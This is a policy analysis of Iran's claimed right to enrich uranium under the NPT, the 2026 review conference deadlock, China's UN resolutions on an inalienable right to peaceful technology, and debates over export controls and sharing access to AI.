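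Iran says the material is for peaceful use. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in September 2026 that enrichment to 60 per cent complied with the NPT, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Аракчи*, 2026). Iran has mentioned medical isotopes and ship propulsion as uses for higher enrichment, but it has no nuclear-powered ships, and a few kilograms would supply a great many isotope targets. More likely, Iran was building up the uranium both to have something to bargain with after the American withdrawal and to shorten the route to a bomb in case it decided to make one.

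The IAEA board's second finding, on 12 June 2025, was that Iran had failed since 2019 to co-operate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Much of the activity dated from the early 2000s or before, and the finding did not rest on the 60 per cent uranium. The board added that the agency could not assure anyone that the programme was exclusively peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. Both findings, twenty years apart, concerned things that Iran had failed to declare, and neither held that enrichment itself was a breach.

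The IAEA's Statute gave Iran a reasonable time to remedy the failures. Iran reacted by announcing another enrichment plant. Early the next morning, 13 June, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in. Neither the board nor the Council had authorised the attacks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the fighting that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, but Israel said it could not wait for such proof.

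The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). It also ended most of the inspections that could have shown what Iran was doing. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the IAEA see it (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, Reuters, 2026).

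The United Nations sanctions returned that autumn through snapback, a procedure in the 2015 settlement. A participant could report a serious breach of the deal to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, shortly before the option was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China called the step void because the Europeans had not delivered the trade that the deal promised. The restored resolutions again required Iran to suspend enrichment, although its known enrichment plants were in ruins.

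### The war and the memorandum

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The strikes hit Tehran and other cities, and Iran responded with missiles and drones and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Nuclear sites came under attack in this war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

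Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the memorandum as American officials read it aloud to reporters. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to deal with the enriched uranium at least by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. They agreed to discuss enrichment later, together with other matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs". The version published by Iran's official news agency, as summarised in Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), matches on these points.

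A need is a weaker basis for a claim than a right, because other governments can dispute how much enriched uranium a country needs, and a country with a foreign supplier may not need to produce any. Iran did not give up the right by accepting the word "need" in a temporary text, and its officials have continued to assert it. The wording let the two sides reach an agreement while disagreeing completely about Article IV.

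The United States also promised, as part of a final deal, to end sanctions "including" the resolutions of the Security Council and the IAEA's board. It cannot end the board's resolutions alone, since it has only one of 35 votes. Still, the promise shows that it was willing to trade away the consequences of a compliance finding for concessions on other matters, such as shipping. This partly supports Iran's complaint that governments treat the findings as political instruments. But most settlements of this kind lift penalties, and the inspectors' questions would remain even if the resolutions ended.

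### How the review conference failed

The NPT review conference opened in late April, less than three weeks after the ceasefire. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document early to allow time for bargaining. Flatoff and Kimball count five drafts, which shrank from 13 pages to 8. (Viet spoke of four versions at the close, probably counting only the revisions.)

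The first draft dealt with Iran at length, covering the findings of non-compliance, undeclared material and the attacks on Iranian facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). By the last draft, all of this had been reduced to paragraph 15, which Viet placed in square brackets to show that it was not agreed. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the parties would have expressed serious concern about "unresolved non-compliance" with safeguards agreements and called for a prompt return to compliance. The paragraph named Iran only in its last clause, as a state that "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

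Viet also removed the condemnation of the American and Israeli strikes, leaving a general passage about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities that did not mention Iran. Each side had therefore lost most of what it wanted. The United States had pressed for an explicit reference to Iran's safeguards breaches but got only a sentence about weapons. Iran had wanted the parties to condemn the bombing of sites under IAEA inspection.

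The sentence about weapons is hard to object to on its own. Iran had used almost the same words in the 2015 deal, reaffirming that under no circumstances would it "ever seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and it gave a similar assurance in the memorandum less than four weeks after the conference. But in 2015 Iran made the promise itself, in an agreement that also acknowledged its right and lifted sanctions, whereas the conference document would have had 190 parties make a statement about Iran alone, without mentioning the strikes. The word "never" also goes slightly further than the treaty, which binds a state only while it remains a party. In March, Iranian lawmakers had introduced a bill to leave the NPT.

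The two governments described the outcome differently. The American representative said that the United States had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft, and that Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", had held the other members hostage. The representative added that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and was now refusing access to inspectors. Iran's representative began by speaking of the 168 students killed in their classrooms on the first day of the war, and said that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a state without nuclear weapons and were now using the conference to distort what had happened.

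Neither account can be confirmed, because Viet never put the document to the conference. Viet told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because there was no consensus to block. Elbahtimy explains that when a president formally tables a text, objectors have to object in public. Had Viet tabled this one, either Iran or the United States would have had to do so, depending on whether paragraph 15 kept the sentence. Withholding the text spared both from objecting publicly. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, places more of the responsibility on Washington, citing its insistence both on including the sentence and on excluding the condemnation.

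Elbahtimy adds that other disagreements could also have blocked the document, and that by the last day few of the treaty's usual supporters were enthusiastic about it. Viet had deleted a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected, and another on arrangements for stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. The first deletion bears on the charge of selective treatment, because the document would have warned Iran by name without mentioning North Korea, which joined the NPT, announced that it was leaving and tested nuclear weapons. American officials did not seek that result, and Japan and South Korea resented it, but the comparison would be obvious to an Iranian diplomat.

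In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball argues that a review conference could not settle the Iranian dispute, which the 2018 US withdrawal from the nuclear deal had made harder to resolve, and that the dispute needed sustained diplomacy elsewhere. That seems right, because the conference decides by consensus and any member can block a judgment against itself. The same rule protected the states that had bombed Iran.

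### The position in December 2026

The two governments missed the memorandum's 17 August deadline for a final agreement. By early December they were fighting over the American blockade of Iran's oil exports while Qatar and Pakistan mediated. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reported that the United States wanted Iran to end enrichment and send its stockpile abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief had ruled out sending the uranium to another country. Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, had sided with Iran in October, which Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026) reported approvingly.

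At a conference in Doha on 5 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed that Iran reopen the strait and that the United States in return accept Iranian enrichment for civilian purposes under inspection. Guterres said that the NPT gave countries the right to enrich up to 3.75 per cent, probably misremembering the 3.67 per cent limit from the 2015 deal.

Although the proposal favoured Iran, Iran's mission in Vienna publicly corrected Guterres the next day. It mentioned enrichment to 20 per cent for medical isotopes and above 20 per cent for ship propulsion, according to the Dominican Republic Post. Iran had reason to object, because Guterres's version would have turned a ceiling it had accepted for 15 years in exchange for sanctions relief into a permanent limit on the right itself. The 2015 negotiators had tried to prevent this with their clause on precedents.

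The argument over inspections had also become circular. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the IAEA's board that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and the bombing had left that site undamaged. Iran replied that discussions on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, Associated Press reports. Iran also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the interruption meant blaming the victim.

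A country can reasonably want to keep the location of its uranium from people who intend to bomb it. But the safeguards agreement does not let a state suspend inspections on its own judgement, and a government diverting uranium to a weapon would want the same secrecy. Iran's parliament was meanwhile considering an expedited version of the bill to leave the NPT. Araghchi said the treaty had failed to protect Iran.

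### Cover or selective punishment

There is strong evidence that Iran used its Article IV right as cover before 2003. It concealed its enrichment programme for 18 years, and for part of that time it was also working on the design of a weapon. The evidence for later years is more circumstantial. Iran built Fordow in secret, accumulated uranium that none of its civilian projects required, and for years gave the IAEA inadequate answers about traces of undeclared material. But inspectors monitored the declared plants until June 2025 and reported no diversion from them. The record is consistent with a government that wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had not decided to build one. A programme kept for that purpose falls outside the peaceful enrichment that Foster's 1968 assurance covered.

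Iran says others have punished it selectively. In October its envoy Gholamhossein Darzi accused the IAEA and the Security Council of "blatant hypocrisy", according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026). The facts that support this charge are the leniency towards South Korea, the American withdrawal while Iran was complying, and the strikes that began within a day of the second finding. One of the attackers, Israel, has never joined the NPT and almost certainly has nuclear weapons. Iran's argument is weakest on the findings themselves, because unequal treatment can show that others deserved a finding too, but not that Iran declared its material.

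The two charges can both be true, which makes it hard to draw a clean lesson about rights from the case. It is easier to compare how each penalty affected inspections. The IAEA saw the most between 2016 and 2018, when Iran was receiving something in return. It saw less after Washington stopped providing the benefits, and since the bombing it has not been able to say where the most dangerous material is. Calling the benefit a right did not prevent any of the penalties, but it let Iran present each refusal as a defence of the treaty. That argument was more persuasive when the other side had skipped the procedures in the treaty and the IAEA's Statute.

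## How the claim spread from nuclear energy to all technology

Iran claims its right as a party to the NPT. Since 2021 China has persuaded the United Nations General Assembly four times to recognise a similar right for every state and for technology in general, and Chinese officials now connect that right with AI. Some of the resolutions' wording comes from Article IV, and some comes from two later treaties, on biological and chemical weapons, whose drafters had borrowed from the NPT.

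### Biology and chemistry

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, prohibits germ and toxin weapons. In nearly the same words as Article IV(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its Article X commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of germs and toxins, and gives them the right to take part in that exchange. Parties able to help must also co-operate in applying biology to preventing disease.

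The drafters did not copy Article IV(1). Article X contains a claim to co-operation, but the word "inalienable" does not appear in it.

The convention also has no inspectors. A fermenter that makes vaccine can grow anthrax, and an exporter has no inspection record to check before selling one. Yet Article III forbids parties to pass the means of making germ weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", so exporters have to judge for themselves whether a sale satisfies both articles. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

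The system for carrying out Article X is modest. A support unit runs a database of requests for and offers of help, according to a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). In 2022 the parties agreed to develop a fuller mechanism.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further. Article XI permits parties to develop, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals for any purpose the convention does not prohibit, and gives them a claim to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information. It also forbids them to maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Neither of the older treaties contains a duty that specific.

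Since 2000, the same convention has barred its parties from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. One of these, thiodiglycol, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Article XII allows the parties to suspend a member's rights and privileges if it fails to correct a breach. They used this power against Syria in 2021, after investigators had concluded that its air force had dropped chemical weapons. Syria lost its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation that runs the convention, but the decision did not restrict its trade in chemicals.

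SIPRI points out that none of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology and that each sets requirements for the importing state. Exporting governments have added their own requirements.

### The quarrel over supplier groups

Exporters co-ordinate their controls in four groups that operate outside the treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the one that matters for Article IV. The Australia Group covers chemicals, germs and the equipment for handling them. Its members began meeting in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from imported materials. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as electronics and computers. Members of each group agree on lists of goods, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. A country can join a group only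 if existing members agree. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three.

The developing countries' grievance is strongest over chemicals. In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were ending, the members of the Australia Group promised to review their export controls, with the stated aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. The group still exists. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that nothing in the text obliged the United States to weaken its export controls.

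Members of the group say that their controls fulfil the convention's ban on helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons. Their critics in the Non-Aligned Movement reply that a country which has joined, declared its plants and admitted inspectors has already given the assurance that suppliers want. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one about enrichment plants, because Article XI expressly forbids incompatible restrictions and the suppliers themselves had raised the expectation. But the parties have never agreed on whether a control meant to stop diversion is "incompatible" when it affects a country with a clean record.

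### Four adoptions

In late 2021 China took the general complaint to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. China Daily (2021) described the draft resolution as China's first proposal on arms control at the UN in 30 years. By then the United States had been restricting sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for more than two years, and it had just announced the AUKUS submarine pact. Huang, reporting the committee's vote for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted an observer who called the pact "a typical non-peaceful military exchange".

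China's resolution had 26 other co-sponsors, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). They included Russia, Pakistan and many smaller African states, but not Brazil, India, Indonesia or South Africa.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted it again in 2022 by 94 to 53, with 28 abstentions, and in 2024 by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The fourth adoption was in December 2026.

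In the first three versions, as SIPRI summarises them, the Assembly reaffirmed that measures against the spread of weapons should not hamper co-operation on peaceful technology, and noted with concern that "undue" export restrictions were hampering it. In the 2022 text, the Assembly called for the supplier groups to be open to all states. By 2024 China had settled for "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which leaves the groups free to choose their members. That year the Assembly also criticised the restrictions more sharply, calling them "increasing" and saying that some were "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" which governments were trying to impose through the supplier groups.

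Singapore and New Zealand, both small trading countries, reached opposite conclusions about the resolution. Singapore voted for it in 2021 and called it compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55*, 2021). New Zealand voted against it. Its delegate said the 2024 draft, despite that year's changes, would still undermine efforts against the spread of weapons and sensitive technologies (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *United Nations General Assembly*). The two countries could disagree because the Assembly has never defined the word "undue", which can cover almost any restriction or almost none.

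### From treaty parties to all states

The most important phrase in the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) is in the preamble, where member states recognised "the inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology, including equipment and materials as well as information.

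Most of these words come from Article IV, but there "inalienable" describes only the right in paragraph 1, not the exchange in paragraph 2. The resolution joins the two, so that a country's claim to other countries' co-operation becomes inalienable as well. It also drops the words "nuclear energy", so the phrase could apply to a research reactor, a fermenter or a rack of AI chips.

The change from "all the Parties" to "all States" matters even more. The resolution recognises the same right for India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, as for Malaysia, which has renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors. The first three cannot say, as Iran does, that they have earned access to peaceful technology by renouncing weapons, so the right needs a different basis.

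China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) that states have a right to peaceful use because they need it to realise their right to development, and that this right is "not a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations".

Access to technology is harder to lose when it follows from a right to development than when it is one side of a bargain. A state that breaks its side of a bargain can expect to forfeit some of what it was promised. Under a right to development, a breach does not automatically give others a reason to withdraw access, just as a conviction for theft does not end a person's right to schooling. A government defending a suspension would have to show that it was necessary for security, not just that the other state had broken its promise.

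The resolution keeps one limit, that the right "should not be abused for proliferation purposes". But no agency inspects technology in general, so nobody is responsible for deciding when a state has abused the right. The limit also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, so a state that used imported computing power for cyberattacks on hospitals would not obviously have breached it.

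For a country that wants technology, however, the resolution delivers less than its language suggests. The Assembly urged members "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", a phrase that closely follows Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inside that convention, a delegate can hold a restriction up against specific obligations. Outside it, a government that has never undertaken to export AI chips has little for its restriction to be incompatible with. (Trade agreements may be an exception, and China has challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization.)

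China also accepts that states have the sovereign power to control dual-use goods "as necessary". If every exporter may decide what is necessary, an importer cannot insist that any particular exporter honor the right. China is really demanding a say in the decision. Its working paper calls participation in making the rules on non-proliferation and export control another "inalienable right of all Member States".

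Repeated adoption has not made the phrase law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a series of Assembly resolutions, passed against substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, fell short of showing that states regarded the rule in them as legally binding. The 53 governments opposed to China's resolution include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which together supply most of the equipment and designs for advanced chips. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, nevertheless told the First Committee in October 2026 that peaceful use of science and technology was an inalienable right of all countries "under international law", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

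Some supporters of every state's right to technology have also argued in nuclear meetings that access should depend on joining the NPT. Iran voted for the 2024 resolution a few months after asking NPT parties for a total ban on nuclear trade with non-members. Most Arab governments voted for it too, and in May 2026 the Arab Group opposed further exemptions for non-members. These governments can point out that the Assembly made its request "without prejudice" to non-proliferation obligations, but it is still difficult to argue for both positions.

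### Who changed their votes

SIPRI compared the votes of 2022 and 2024, between which support rose from 94 states to 105. Fifteen states voted yes in 2024 that had not done so in 2022, and four earlier supporters did not vote yes again. Only nine of the fifteen had changed position. Liberia and Nauru had voted no in 2022, while Botswana, Brazil, Colombia, Madagascar, the Maldives, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Seychelles had abstained. The other six, including Azerbaijan and Zambia, had not voted in 2022. Of the four earlier supporters, Côte d'Ivoire abstained in 2024 and the other three did not vote. Argentina went from abstaining to voting no.

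SIPRI explains the support only in general terms, not state by state. It thinks China appealed to grievances that many developing countries already had, especially about national export controls and about sanctions by the United States, the European Union and other Western states. The supplier groups and their admission rules were probably a lesser concern. Supporters were also disappointed that, in their view, some governments had not kept the promises on technology in the three weapons treaties.

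Domestic politics and relations with Beijing probably influenced some votes as well. Brazil and Argentina both changed presidents between the two votes, and their positions shifted as one would expect from the new governments. Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in January 2024, and by that autumn it was a co-sponsor. But Honduras, which had made the same switch in 2023, still abstained.

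The UN General Assembly's First Committee's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) records 102 votes for the whole draft but only 87, in a separate vote, for keeping the paragraph that complained of undue restrictions. Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the draft but abstained on that paragraph, and eleven other supporters did not vote on it. Iran's abstention is surprising. It may have disliked the reference to coercive measures "that violate international law", which could imply that others are lawful. Brazil and Singapore more likely endorsed the principle but did not want to join the accusation.

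Brazil's vote is the most significant because Brazil was the outgoing chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which also belong to at least one supplier group, have voted yes every time. India and Mexico have abstained.

### AI and the chip controls

On 4 December 2026 Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, welcomed the resolution's fourth adoption. According to Xinhua, Guo said that AI and other emerging technologies were developing rapidly while the North–South gaps in technology and development kept widening. Guo said the resolution expressed developing countries' legitimate demands, and that abusing export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" had no popular support. Guo called the majority large but gave no figures.

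The demand itself seems to have changed little. After the First Committee approved the draft, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, described it as urging states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). That is nearly the 2024 wording, but Chinese officials now mention different technology when they explain the demand.

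Fifteen days before Guo spoke, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in November that the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls had restricted the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese AI developers could still rent them in other countries. The new rule is meant to prevent this.

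It extends controls that the United States began in October 2022. American officials said then that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear and other weapons programmes. According to SIPRI, Washington also treats any export to China as a potential transfer to the defence industry, because the Chinese government wants its armed forces to benefit from civilian technology under a strategy known as military-civil fusion.

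Under nuclear safeguards, others presume that a state's nuclear work is peaceful unless inspectors find otherwise. Rented chips carry no such presumption, because nobody inspects what a company computes on them, and the same chips can train a medical model or help to design a missile. The American rule therefore depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. This resembles Sokolski's strict reading of Article IV, in which an activity counts as peaceful only if inspectors can keep it peaceful. A Chinese company with entirely civilian plans cannot earn better treatment by passing an inspection.

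The military rationale is reasonable, but it isn't the only one American officials have given. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. SIPRI also notes that officials have spoken of using export controls to stay ahead. A policy with that aim would hold back peaceful uses too, so China's complaint is much stronger against it than against the military rationale.

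The November rule is aimed at China, but it also affects countries that host data centres for Chinese customers and are not accused of any wrongdoing. A Biden administration plan published in January 2025 was a clearer example of a restriction on developing countries. It would have given 18 allies and partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped access for most other countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, but also Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the plan. For most poor countries, shortages of money and electricity are more immediate obstacles to building AI data centres than American licences.

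Support for a general right to technology may not carry over to AI. On 25 November 2026, another General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing AI governance by 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). There were 47 abstentions, almost twice as many as on the peaceful-uses resolution in 2024, but the comparison is loose because the two texts asked governments for different things.

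### The Western replies

In the 2024 debates some Western governments suggested that China had proposed the resolution because of its own quarrel with Western trade restrictions. They also named military-civil fusion as one of the main obstacles to effective export controls. China does have an interest in the resolution, because it can outvote the United States in the General Assembly but has no seat in three of the four supplier groups. It also restricts exports itself, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. This does not contradict its working paper, which accepts national controls, but it suggests that China would apply the word "undue" mainly to other governments' restrictions. But China's interest does not settle whether the complaint is correct, and Botswana and Colombia had no chip dispute with Washington when they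 changed their votes.

The other reply is that the controls do little harm. SIPRI reports that some states see no evidence that the controls measurably affect economic development or access to advanced technology. These states cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high-technology goods. Controls may increase this trade by reassuring suppliers, but it could equally be that countries with a large trade in advanced goods adopt controls because they have more reason to.

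The United States has also argued that export controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade and that it denies only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. China replies in its working paper, which refers only to "a certain country", that this 1 per cent consists of the most advanced equipment and that most of the rejected applications come from developing countries. The first point is good, because a country's share of world trade in chips is a poor guide to what it could do with them. The paper gives no figures for the second.

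SIPRI found that the 2024 debate did little to clarify how well technology transfer was working, because delegates mostly argued about trade shares and licence numbers. It cites recent analyses in which supplier restrictions are one factor among many and sanctions often matter more than export controls. So the developing countries have a better case against sanctions than against the supplier groups, although the resolution criticises both.

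The supplier groups have so far carried on much as before. China still takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and SIPRI considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine far more disruptive, since three of the groups need Russia's consent for important decisions. Outside the groups, many countries that voted for the resolution or abstained have copied the groups' control lists into their own laws, often with Western help. No treaty obliges them to keep those lists up to date, and SIPRI warns that further unilateral restrictions could make them less willing to do so.

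## Proposals for sharing AI as a right or on conditions

Governments have been more cautious in the documents they negotiated about AI itself than in China's peaceful-uses resolutions. The strongest language of entitlement a poor country can cite comes from human-rights texts written decades before today's AI systems. Most detailed plans for sharing AI come from researchers in Britain and the United States, who usually make access conditional on safety.

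### Older rights that could cover AI

In Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the treaty's more than 170 parties recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The wording does not exclude AI, and the committee of independent experts that monitors the covenant discussed AI in its 2020 commentary on science.

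Because the covenant is a treaty, Article 15 creates legal duties, which each government owes mostly to the people under its own rule. The right belongs to people rather than to states. Article 2 requires a government to use "the maximum of its available resources" to realise the covenant's rights progressively. Kenya, for instance, must do what its resources allow to bring useful AI to Kenyans.

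What Kenya could demand from a richer country is much less clear. Article 2 also refers to "international assistance and co-operation", which the committee takes to mean that developed countries should help others build up their science and technology. But during talks in 2005 on a complaints procedure for the covenant, several donor governments, including Britain, Canada and France, accepted only a moral obligation to help, not a legal entitlement to receive help. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 15 does not bind it.

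The covenant is more useful to a country that already receives AI and is about to lose it. In a 1997 comment on economic sanctions, the committee wrote that a country's inhabitants do not forfeit their basic economic and social rights because their leaders have broken rules on peace and security. The same reasoning would apply if other states suspended a country's access to AI. They would need a better justification than the government's misconduct to cut off a system that hospitals use to read X-rays. Withholding the computing power that a ministry uses to train its own models would hardly affect the right. However, the committee's comments do not bind states, and sanctions have often harmed civilians since 1997.

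Article 1 of the Declaration on the Right to Development describes development as an "inalienable human right" of every person and all peoples. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions, and the United States cast the vote against. Member states also declared a duty to co-operate in ensuring that right, but the declaration is not binding and does not specify what any country must hand over. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the Assembly a draft treaty that would make the right binding.

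China already bases its claim to technology on the right to development. To extend that claim to AI, a government has to show that AI has become necessary for development. The 1986 declaration refers to education, health services, food, housing and employment, and a country can still provide all of these without advanced AI. That may change if AI becomes as basic to an economy as electricity. The declaration also puts the human person at the centre of development, so a government that demands computing power under it should expect questions about whether its own citizens would benefit.

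### What governments have promised about AI

The UN General Assembly's main text on sharing AI is resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China introduced it, and member states resolved to close the gaps in AI between and within countries, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, did not yet have real access to the technology.

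The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote, which China has never achieved with its peaceful-uses resolutions. Their contents differ. In 78/311, governments set themselves an aim, encouraged others to lower technological barriers and called for co-operation. None took on a duty to supply anything, so the United States had little reason to object.

Resolution 78/311 calls for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", which is its phrase most relevant to the dispute over chips. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) emphasises the phrase, and China can cite it against American export controls. But a summary by the American Society of International Law notes that the resolution does not cover military uses, and American officials justify the controls mainly by pointing to China's armed forces,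 so both governments can claim to respect the phrase.

In September 2024 United Nations member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of shared goals for digital technology that includes closing "all digital divides". An expert body appointed by the secretary-general had recommended a Global Fund on AI to pay for computing power, data and training in poorer countries. Member states did not create the fund, but they asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the recommendation into account.

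The secretary-general's report followed in July 2025 and aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. A guaranteed minimum is close to an entitlement, but if the money is voluntary, a country that remains below the minimum cannot identify anyone who has failed to pay. O'Neill identified this weakness in rights to goods such as health care.

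India asked for wider access to AI at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain and the first held in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Two Indian officials wrote in an article about the summit that developing nations should go from being "AI takers" to "AI makers" (reported in The Statesman, *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*).

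Ninety countries have endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). They recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible. They also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, "a voluntary and non-binding framework". Diplomats "take note" of a document to mention it without endorsing it. The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

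Singh and Garg (2026), in *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, describe the charter more generously, as a "collective commitment" that governments adopted in the declaration. Saurabh Garg chaired the working group behind the charter, in which more than 30 countries discussed how to share computing power, data, models and skilled people. The group also produced MAITRI, a platform to connect governments and researchers to these resources so that each country does not have to start from scratch. The platform could prove useful, but a country that finds nothing on it has no grounds for complaint. The American delegation warned against centralised global control of generative AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*.

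In July 2026 Uruguay spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly with China at the UN. The statement does not use the word "right" (Group of 77, 2026). The coalition asked for permanent programmes to build up institutions, for technology transfer, and for fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It also asked governments to put into operation the voluntary financing options that the secretary-general had set out a year earlier.

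Many of the same governments had voted less than two years earlier for the peaceful-uses resolution, with its inalienable right, and they have not given up their claim to that right. But the coalition wants money, so it has reason to avoid words that donors would reject. It said it would judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries gained "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". For now, the main bloc of poor countries is asking for AI as assistance rather than as an entitlement.

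### Looking for agreed language in Geneva

Governments did not negotiate a joint text at the Geneva dialogue, though it was the obvious place to find common wording. The Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of what they had heard, which does not commit any government to its wording.

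In the digest on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs list four areas of "emerging convergence". They call investment, co-operation and access to relevant technologies "essential" because of the wide gaps between countries. They add that countries need capacity as well as access, which CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* explains as the ability to develop, shape and govern AI. Human rights come under a separate heading, with emphasis on protecting children from harm. The co-chairs do not describe access itself as a right or discuss when anyone may withdraw it.

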